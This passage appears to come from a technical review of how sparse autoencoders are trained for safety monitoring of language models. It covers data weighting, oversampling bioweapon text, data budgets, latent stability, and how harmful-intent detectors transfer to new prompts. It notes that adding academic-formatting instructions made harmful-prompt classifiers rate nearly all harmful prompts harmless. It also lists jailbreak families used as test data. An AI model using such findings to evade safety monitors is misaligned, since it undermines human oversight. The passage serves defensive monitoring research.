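Most pipelines give every recorded token equal weight, so a long document contributes more activations than a short one. Taking a fixed number of positions from each document instead could increase the share of activations from harmful requests, because a model that refuses usually writes a short reply. Suppose one conversation in 100 is harmful and has 80 tokens, while the others have 800. Harmful conversations then supply about 0.1% of the activations under equal weighting and 1% if each conversation supplies the same number. There is no gain if harmful and harmless conversations have the same length.

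Weighting each token equally is a convention, not a tested choice, and there is little evidence on whether weighting each passage equally would be better. Wang and colleagues' Mean-Chunk loss counts each passage once, whatever its length, while the token-level SAEs give each token equal weight. But the Mean-Chunk SAE also averages activations, so the results can't isolate the effect of the weighting.

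Shuffling activations is also mostly a convention, and *Gemma Scope* did not test it systematically. Li and colleagues filled a buffer with 262,144 activations, shuffled it, trained on half of them and replaced that half with new ones. At any buffer size, shuffling discards token order, which itself contains information.

### Temporal SAEs

The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change constantly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate latents for meaning from latents for individual words. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level content and trains them to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own. The other 80% help reconstruct what remains.

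The pipeline loads activations in pairs, each with its predecessor in the text, and shuffles the pairs instead of the single activations. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the strengths of the high-level latents on the later token of pair $i$, and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ their strengths on the earlier one. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $N$ pairs in a batch, training adds the term

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

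and a matching term with the roles of the two tokens reversed. The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the requirement by making the high-level latents the same everywhere.

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on the Pile for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes on their latents were considerably better than probes on ordinary SAEs at identifying a question's topic and which question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. Reconstruction hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the two ordinary types. Automatic interpretability scores were the same as for the ordinary types in Gemma but slightly lower in Pythia, where the temporal SAE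 scored 0.81 and the ordinary types scored 0.83 and 0.85.

When the team paired each Pythia token with a random earlier token from a window of about 25, instead of with its immediate neighbour, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Pairing neighbouring tokens is therefore one of the few position choices that have been tested directly.

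One safety example used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between pairs of replies. The temporal SAE linked rejected replies to latents for crime and violence, and for formal language and quotations. The formal language and quotation latents appeared because rejected replies in this dataset tended to be longer. An ordinary SAE gave mostly irrelevant latents, such as one for bicycle parts. This is promising, but it compares only a few latents on one dataset and doesn't give a detection rate for harmful text.

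When the researchers joined unrelated texts into one sequence, some high-level latents from an earlier text stayed active in a later one. They suggest that the model may retain the earlier context, the kind of interference that Li and colleagues attribute to block training. But the SAE's training loss also rewards latents for staying active, so the carry-over could come partly from the SAE.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses temporal SAEs to study reasoning because reasoning unfolds over many generated tokens. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, a temporal SAE was one of the two token-level types that failed to detect backtracking without cue words. It did better at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, where the correct match was among its top five candidates 64.1% of the time. The figure was 77.0%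 for an SAE trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage.

For harmful requests, temporal training seems best suited to learning latents for a subject or intention that persists through a passage. It has no obvious benefit for a refusal signal that peaks on a few control tokens, and the unconstrained 80% of latents would probably have to represent that signal. It also doesn't change how often rare contexts appear in the training data.

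## Dangerous biology and other rare subjects: adding scarce text on purpose

Changing which token positions enter the training set does little for a subject that hardly appears in the texts. A team that cares about such a subject can oversample it by finding or writing text about it and adding that text to the training mixture. Anthropic tried this with biological weapons in 2024, a few months after publishing its work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

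### Extra text about biological weapons

The SAE with 34 million latents had only a few latents about biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. The latents most relevant to harmful biology prompts responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The team then mixed synthetic text about bioweapons into the SAE's training data. In the resulting SAE, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussion of modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the spread of viral particles.

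We would expect this from the average loss. In the earlier example, a latent for burglary requests reduced the average loss by a hundredth as much as a latent for recipes did. Raising the requests' share of tokens from 0.001% to 0.1% would make the two reductions equal. A broad concept may therefore need only a little added text, but a narrow topic needs far more. If the topic makes up 0.1% of the tokens in the added text, it would reach 0.1% of the whole mixture only if the mixture consisted entirely of that text.

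Anthropic doesn't report what share of the text in this experiment was synthetic or the number of latents gained, and it asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The comparison also covers only the few latents that mattered most to a classifier, so it can't show what the rest of the dictionary gained or lost.

In a later experiment, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) adapted an SAE from *Llama Scope* using equal parts of general text and safety text. The safety text came from 51 public sources and included jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. After adaptation, the number of safety-related latents rose from 54,390 to 58,729 on one set of prompts and from 30,861 to 34,367 on another. Most of the new latents related to harmful topics such as money laundering and stalking,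 and a second group related to jailbreak templates.

These are gains of 8% and 11%, which is modest for a mixture that was half safety text. The criterion for a "safety" latent must have been loose for tens of thousands to pass it. On the first set, 11,776 of the final safety latents were not among the original safety latents, so about 7,400 of the originals must have dropped out. Some may have changed meaning, while others may only have fallen below the cut-off.

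Oversampling isn't always necessary to find relevant latents. *CRISP* (2025), which presents a method for removing dangerous knowledge from models, identified biosecurity latents in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by comparing latent activity on harmful and harmless texts. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, already had explanations for these latents. But a latent that separates harmful from harmless texts may respond to virology in general, and a monitor that used it would then flag much ordinary medicine.

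### Classifiers built on the new latents

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, another informal Anthropic note, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, tested whether such latents help detect harmful prompts. The team trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, using either latent strengths or raw activations from the middle of the residual stream as inputs. They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. The training data for both SAEs included extra synthetic biology text.

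A prompt has many tokens, so the classifier needs a rule for turning their activations into one set of inputs. Bricken and colleagues tried the last token alone and the maximum of each latent over the whole prompt. With the maximum, latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic test sets. On a test set labelled "human", the last token worked better than the maximum in the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which may let it overfit to synthetic text.

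Latents had their clearest advantage over raw activations on unfamiliar formats. One test set consisted of another set's prompts, either translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as plain characters. The SAE for this test came from a "90% bio mix", a name that suggests biology text filled most of the training mixture. The classifier on latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations, which means the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one was 4% rather than 10%. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in texting shorthand also changed how the classifier on raw activations classified it, but didn't affect the classification based on latents.

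Oversampling improved the latent classifiers on every test set except the "human" one. The SAE, the classifier and the test sets where results improved all relied on synthetic text, so part of the improvement may come from learning how synthetic prompts are written. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline and suggest they may be preferable where performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

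### From a few seed texts to a training set

Synthetic text can fill a gap, and so can real text found by searching a large corpus. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of the subject, retrieve similar documents from text like the model's pretraining data, and fine-tune a general SAE on those documents to produce what they call a specialised SAE.

In their main experiment, 9,200 tokens of physics papers served as the seed. The search expanded them to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, which is about 1,500 times as much text. They compared three ways of searching:

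- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words.
- Dense retrieval turns the seed and each document into vectors with an embedding model and picks the documents with the most similar vectors.
- TracIn picks documents whose effect on the SAE's parameters during training would be most like the effect of the seed. It is expensive, so the team applied it only to the best 1% from one of the other methods.

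The team fine-tuned a 16,384-latent SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B on the data each method selected, then measured how well the model predicted physics text using the SAE's reconstructions. Dense retrieval beat BM25, adding TracIn improved either one slightly, and all of these methods beat further training on all of OpenWebText. The methods ranked much the same on toxic text, where they expanded a seed of about 4,000 tokens to 5.25 million.

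To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues looked at which words each latent makes the model more likely to produce. They counted a word as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent. At the same L0, the specialised SAE covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than the SAE trained further on the whole corpus. This measures latent coverage only indirectly, since a latent can promote a word without responding to the concept behind it.

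Retrieval can find only what the corpus contains. It should work for dangerous biology because people write about it, but a search for deception by a language model would mostly return stories about deceptive people or machines. Muhamed and colleagues mention deception as a possible application but did not test it.

### The tilted objective

Even a specialised training set has its own common and rare parts, and the average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average over a batch of $N$ activations with

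$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}(x_i)}\right)$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

Suppose 99% of activations are common and have a loss of 1, while 1% are rare and have a loss of 3. The SAE has room for one more latent, which could either refine the common activations, lowering their loss to 0.9, or cover the rare ones, lowering their loss to 1. The table shows the tilted loss in each case and the rare group's weight in the training update before the latent is added.

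| Tilt $t$ | No new latent | Refine common | Cover rare | Weight of rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

Covering the rare material gives a lower loss than refining the common material when the tilt is 2, but a higher loss when the tilt is 0 or 1.

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, which should make training depend almost entirely on the activation with the largest error in each batch. In a toy test with a model trained on children's stories and an SAE of 64 latents, the tilted SAE had a slightly higher average error but a lower error on rare words. On physics and toxic text, tilting increased the share of covered words that were rare. It also made latents active on more tokens, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as giving up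 precise control for better recall. Explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the activity of tilted latents better than the activity of latents from retrieval alone.

Tilting gives more weight to activations with high loss, and rarity is only one cause of high loss. If a pipeline keeps the first token of each text, which has a massive activation, a strongly tilted objective could mostly train the autoencoder to reconstruct that token. Tilting also works only on activations that are in the batch. A context that supplies one activation in 50,000 is absent from about 92% of batches of 4,096, so tilting can supplement added text but can't replace it. Tilting also takes more compute, and Muhamed and colleagues warn that high tilts can make training unstable.

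### The worst-served group

One test of specialised SAEs used a classifier built on Pythia-70M that learned to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned gender as much as profession. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it was right only 24.4% of the time for the group it handled worst.

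The team then removed the latents most responsible for the dependence on gender. They did this once with general SAEs and once with versions fine-tuned on 8 million tokens they had retrieved from the Pile using only five biographies. The table shows accuracy for the worst group. "Cut" SAEs kept only 4,096 of their 32,768 latents, and "retrained" means the team trained the classifier again on its original data after removing the latents.

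| SAE | Latents removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAE gained 12.5 points before retraining but only half a point afterwards. Specialising made a lasting difference only for the cut dictionaries, which had probably lost latents the task needed. So a specialised SAE seems most useful when the general one lacks the relevant latents. Gender and professions are not rare in web text, which may be why the full general SAE did so well. This experiment also used the ordinary average loss, so the tilted objective did not cause the gain.

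### Fine-tuning, boosting and reweighting

Fine-tuning the whole SAE, as Muhamed and colleagues did, can overwrite what it knew before. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, propose leaving the first SAE unchanged and training a second, small one on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the first SAE's reconstruction of $x$, the second takes $x$ as its input and learns to predict the error:

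$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\big) \approx x - \hat{x}$$

In use, the two outputs add up to $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second decoder has no offset, so it adds nothing on text that activates none of its latents.

The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an SAE trained on educational web pages. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token in training. The table compares it with other remedies on United Nations debates, with each method given a billion tokens of them. "Stitching" means fine-tuning a copy of the SAE, then moving the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original.

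| Method | UN debates: variance explained | UN debates: L0 | General text: variance explained | General text: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.695 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| 1,024 added latents, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Second SAE on errors | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |

Full fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction of the debates but made reconstruction of other text much worse. Fine-tuning on chemistry did more harm, lowering explained variance on general text to 0.448. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned on far less text, so their SAEs may have degraded less.

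Boosting avoids that damage but is only slightly better than simply adding latents. On Russian text, adding latents explained slightly more variance than boosting (0.741 against 0.725) but used nine more active latents per token. Boosting also needs more real text than most safety-relevant subjects have. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this loss became negligible only after about 200 million.

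Training a second SAE on the first one's errors poses a further problem for safety work. If the first SAE already reconstructs harmful requests well by combining latents for cars, locks and theft, the second has little error from which to learn a latent for harmful requests. In the refusal experiments, a direction was scattered in this way in an SAE with good overall reconstruction. However, Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on an SAE's errors spotted harmful biology about as well as one trained on the full activations. They suspect this is because the sparsity penalty in their SAEs shrinks latent strengths and leaves traces of every latent in the error. If so, a second SAE would partly relearn the first one's latents. Koriagin and colleagues' own Qwen SAE limits the number of active latents instead, which should reduce this problem.

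Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss itself. Their weighted SAE multiplies the error in each coordinate $i$ of the activation by a weight $\gamma_i$ before squaring:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W}}(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Cui and colleagues give less weight to activation coordinates in which many features mix, because features that share a coordinate can interfere with each other. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one coordinate, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation records only the difference of 0.2, so the SAE recovers 0.2 for the first feature and nothing for the second. In Pythia-160M, the weighting raised automatic interpretability scores by 3.8 points on average. However, the weights apply to coordinates, not to examples, so a token about a rare subject counts no more than any other.

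Their theory leaves out the sparsity penalty and assumes that features occur independently and with equal probability, that overlapping features have opposing directions, and that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. Under these assumptions, an SAE with enough latents recovers every feature perfectly as all of them become extremely rare, because two features then almost never occur together. This result is compatible with the evidence that rare concepts lack latents, because the theory assumes unlimited training data and equally frequent features, so it can't describe a rare feature competing with common ones for a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise caution that its guarantees don't automatically extend to the activations of real language models.

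Weighting each example would come closer to what a safety team needs. Multiplying the loss on a rare slice by 100 has the same effect on the average loss as making the slice 100 times as common, but it adds no new examples, so overfitting to the existing ones is more likely. Another approach is to set in advance how often groups of latents should be active, though nobody knows the real frequencies for dangerous contexts in a language model. In a synthetic test described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one such method recovered all the true features when the chosen frequencies covered the real ones, but only 3.9% when they didn't.

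### What narrow data can cost

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue for training only on the subject of interest. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than *Gemma Scope* SAEs of the same width, although the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had trained on billions of tokens. Many of the medical SAEs' latents also had specific clinical meanings, such as infectious mononucleosis. However, some of the gain may come from learning the layout that the medical texts shared. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise accounting for data budgets when comparing general and specialised dictionaries, because gains from better coverage can be mistaken for gains from a better method.

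Training on narrow text may scatter each concept over many latents, a worry already raised about the refusal SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues instead expect narrow training to reduce splitting and absorption. Their reconstruction scores can't show which is right, because splitting a concept also lowers the error. Some indirect evidence supports the worry. Muhamed and colleagues' specialised SAEs reconstructed physics better than the baseline, but those trained without the tilt had latents that were no easier to explain, and the team links this to earlier work where wider SAEs had finer and less interpretable latents. In Koriagin and colleagues' chemistry test, however, the 1,024 new latents were somewhat easier to explain than the general ones. Adding only a small number of new latents may therefore be a sensible precaution, though no experiment here varied the number to test this.

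Oversampling also makes latents look more specific than they will be in use. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of tokens in harmful requests and on 0.1% of all other tokens. If half the tokens in the training mixture come from harmful requests, 99.9% of the latent's activity there is on harmful text, and it looks like an almost perfect detector. If one token in 50,000 comes from a harmful request in real use, less than 2% of its activity is on harmful text. Oversampling can also change activation rates across a whole dictionary, as it did in the fully fine-tuned SAE, whose L0 on general text rose from 50 to 81. Explanations and alarm thresholds should therefore be based on ordinary traffic, with the rare examples evaluated separately.

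Training on synthetic text adds the risk of learning its style instead of its subject, and Bricken and colleagues found that their own classifiers had done this. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which are unrelated to whether a request is dangerous. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers on latents and on raw activations both rated almost all of them harmless. Both had learned the same shortcut, but the team needed the latents to find it. An attack based on the most heavily weighted raw coordinates was far less effective.

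Real text can cause a similar problem. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their small physics seed, results improved on other physics papers but worsened on physics questions written as instructions. Word-matching retrieval also did poorly on those questions. A team that adds text on purpose should therefore write or collect harmless examples in the same styles as the harmful ones, and reserve some human-written prompts in a different format for testing.

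## From 5 million to 500 million tokens: how much data, and which activations

After choosing its texts, a team must still decide how many activations to train on and, if it can't use all of them, which to keep. Ghosh and colleagues tested both choices by training SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations and comparing two ways of picking the smaller sets.

### The experiment

The experiments used FineWeb text and one middle layer of each of three models: layer 6 of Pythia-160M, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents (always 65,000 for Qwen) and came in four types: ReLU (the standard type), JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent strengths in a whole batch, so some tokens get more active latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs have nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation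 on its own.

The language model processed a stream of 500 million tokens, and its activations filled a buffer. Each time the buffer filled, the pipeline kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of it and then refilled it, which gave total budgets of 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. Even the smallest budget required the model to process the whole stream.

Ghosh and colleagues state that they took the same number of optimisation steps at every budget and used each selected activation once. With their batches of 2,048, these can't both be true, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill 244,000. If the small-budget SAEs took fewer steps, some of the differences below come from shorter training. The sparsity of the ReLU SAEs suggests that the small-budget ones didn't take fewer steps. The sparsity penalty took 5,000 steps to reach full strength, yet the sparsest 16,000-latent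 SAE for Gemma had nearly the same L0 with 5 million activations (83) as with 500 million (84).

### Reconstruction levels off early

The evaluation used SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. The table gives three of its scores for a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a latent from examples and uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The intervention score measures how well removing a few latents corrects a false association in a classifier, much like the test with professors and nurses. "Farthest-point" is the alternative to random selection and is explained below.

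| Activations | Selection | Loss recovered | Interpretability | Intervention | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Random | 97.9% | 0.815 | 0.352 | 80 |
| 5 million | Farthest-point | 95.1% | 0.819 | 0.243 | 51 |
| 25 million | Random | 98.5% | 0.833 | 0.366 | 81 |
| 25 million | Farthest-point | 97.4% | 0.845 | 0.268 | 55 |
| 50 million | Random | 98.5% | 0.835 | 0.356 | 80 |
| 50 million | Farthest-point | 97.9% | 0.853 | 0.285 | 58 |
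| 500 million | All | 98.7% | 0.821 | 0.354 | 80 |

Training on a random 1% of the activations gave a loss-recovered score within a point of the score from the full set. The other scores mostly had no trend as the budget grew. For example, the best single latent's accuracy at identifying a concept chosen in advance was 73%, 79%, 73% and then 77%.

In the ReLU SAEs, specialised latents absorbed broad ones more when the SAEs were trained on more data. Across twelve configurations for Gemma, the score for avoiding absorption was 0.098 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 500 million activations than with 5 million. This matters for monitoring because a broad latent for harmful requests is less useful if it stays inactive on some kinds of harm.

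### Matching latents one to one

Two SAEs can have similar scores but different latents. To compare the latents directly, Ghosh and colleagues paired those of a small-budget SAE one-to-one with latents of the 500-million-token reference. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

Suppose the small SAE has latents a and b, and the reference has A and B. Latent a has a cosine of 0.8 with A and 0.7 with B, while b has 0.75 with A and 0.2 with B. Both are closest to A, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing a with A and b with B gives a total of 1.0, and the opposite pairing gives 1.45, so the algorithm pairs a with B and b with A.

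The team ran the algorithm once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. The two runs agree on a latent if they give it the same partner. A strict match also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

| Model and SAE type | Strict, 5 million | Strict, 25 million | Strict, 50 million | Agreement, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% | 83% |
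| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% | 82% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% | 69% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% | 80% |

Agreement is much weaker than a strict match because the algorithm gives every latent a partner, however poor. It shows only that the encoder and decoder both lead to the same candidate. In the Gemma BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the two runs agreed on 67% of latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. In one moderately aligned pair from the ReLU SAEs, the latent in the small SAE responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

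Even this agreement may come partly from the SAEs' starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. One of those two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Among tens of thousands of latents, these matching indices are very unlikely to be chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights and kept traces of them. SAEs with different starting weights would probably match less often.

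The paper also proves that an SAE trained on a random sample of any fixed fraction of the data ends up with the same directions as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both runs must minimise the same expected loss, and their average losses must approach it as the data grow. Training must also come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents, though their order may differ. Experiments with different random starts cast doubt on the last condition.

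### How much depends on the random start

Early evidence on this was reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which in that study determined both the starting weights and the data sample.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which introduced the strict-match rule, compared two TopK SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of their 32,768 latents matched. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more stable, which may explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found little cause for concern.

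A latent in the data-budget experiment can therefore lack a match either because an SAE had too little data or because SAEs vary between seeds anyway. Separating the two causes would require a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens with a different seed, and Ghosh and colleagues report none. The closest substitute is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained many TopK SAEs on a billion FineWeb tokens each, changing only the starting weights. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with its own.

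At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 56% of latents were stable in SAEs with 16,384 latents, and 48% were stable in SAEs with 65,536. Two such SAEs should therefore share about half their latents, whereas the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29% with its reference. The stability figures use a looser matching rule, which ignores the encoder and lets several latents have the same partner, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on fewer tokens made latents less reproducible.

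More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 96 SAEs for GPT-2, an older, smaller model, about half the latents were stable and nearly 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

The unstable latents seem to share regions of activation space that SAEs can divide up in many ways, just as two perpendicular arrows can describe any point on a sheet of paper however the pair is rotated. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 true features to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane fairly consistently, but their individual latents within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The proof's last condition fails here because many sets of latents are equally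 good.

A latent used to monitor for a rare danger could be one of the unstable ones. Unstable latents in GPT-2 were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them also hurt reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. But most of the unstable latents responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and nobody has measured the stability of latents for harmful requests or deception.

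Pooling several runs is one remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, these explained almost as much variance as the originals. This method works well for getting a reproducible dictionary, but it is risky for covering rare contexts because it may discard a useful latent that only one run found. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* describes one such latent, which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. It makes sense to search the full pool for safety-relevant latents before filtering it.

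### Random and farthest-point sampling

Uniform random sampling gives every activation in the buffer the same chance of selection. Farthest-point sampling starts with one activation and repeatedly adds whichever is farthest from all those already chosen.

Suppose ten activations lie on a line and we can keep three. Eight are close together at 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.7, and the other two are at 4 and 9. Random sampling keeps each with a probability of 30%, so on average 2.4 of the three come from the group of eight. Farthest-point sampling, starting at 1.0, adds 9 and then 4, so only one of the three comes from that group. The average position in this selection is 4.7, compared with 2.4 in the full set.

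Something similar happened with real activations. At the 5-million budget, farthest-point sampling raised the average norm of the selected activations by 24% in Pythia-160M, 29% in Gemma-2-2B and 34% in Qwen3-8B, while random sampling left it almost unchanged. The increase would probably have been larger if the pipeline had not removed start markers and activations more than ten times the reference norm, because first tokens have huge activations far from all the others, and farthest-point sampling favors distant activations.

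Random sampling gave better reconstruction and generally did better on the intervention tests (see the table above). Farthest-point sampling had the higher interpretability score in 79% of matched comparisons across all models, SAE types and budgets, but the gains were small, averaging about 0.01 for Gemma's ReLU SAEs and 0.026 for its BatchTopK SAEs.

Sparsity may account for much of the gain in the BatchTopK SAEs. Those trained on farthest-point samples had an L0 of 51 to 58 on the test text instead of 80, probably because they learned their activation thresholds from unusually long vectors. Sparser SAEs tended to score higher even with random sampling. With 50 million randomly sampled activations, reducing L0 from 160 to 80 raised the interpretability score from 0.778 to 0.835. If that trend continued, an SAE trained on random samples with an L0 of 58 would score about 0.85, the same as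 the farthest-point SAE. Some Matryoshka SAEs gained more than a similar extrapolation predicts, so sparsity probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

### What this means for rare contexts

Random sampling keeps a rare context's share of the data the same but reduces the number of examples. In the earlier example, conversations are 1,000 tokens long and one in a thousand contains a 20-token harmful request. A stream of 500 million tokens then has 500 such requests, which supply 10,000 activations. Keeping a random 1% leaves about 100 activations, spread over roughly 90 different requests. Stopping after 5 million tokens would also give 100 activations, but from only five requests. The good reconstruction scores at 5 million activations come from randomly sampling a long stream, so they don't show that a short sample of text is enough.

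Farthest-point sampling helps only if the rare context produces unusual activations. If the activation at 4 in the example came from a harmful request, the method would keep it. But if the harmful request were at 1.2, among ordinary questions about cars and locks, the method would not include it in its first five choices. Distance between activations can reflect their norm or odd formatting as easily as a difference in meaning. A team that wants variety of meaning would do better to sort the texts by subject and then sample at random within each group.

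Neither method can select a context that the stream lacks, and all of these activations came from web text. The appendices contain no results for harmful requests, deception or any other rare safety-relevant context. The closest test is SAEBench's unlearning score, which measures whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of a target subject without damaging other knowledge. It was available only for the Gemma models and varied erratically. As the budget grew, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.31 in one JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents, but in one ReLU SAE of the same width it went from 0.15 to 0.17, then fell to 0.14 and 0.03.

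A more direct check would be to run the refusal-direction test of Kissane and colleagues on SAEs trained with each token budget. Until someone does, a small budget seems reasonable for comparing SAE designs on reconstruction, but not for a monitor that depends on one particular latent.

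## Harmful intent and answerability: whether latents work on unfamiliar prompts

A monitor has to work on prompts that weren't available when its latents were chosen, including jailbreaks written to evade it. In early 2025, three groups tested whether latents found on one set of prompts still work on another.

### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful even if it jailbroke the model into complying, so the task differs from detecting refusal.

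The team expected latents to work better than raw activations on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of coordinates, some of which may reflect quirks of the training prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn such quirks.

| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
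| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant", one by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in the text, ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals, find synonyms |
| Number | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites put dangerous text inside a safe task, such as counting the words in that text, so a detector that responds only to dangerous words would raise false alarms.

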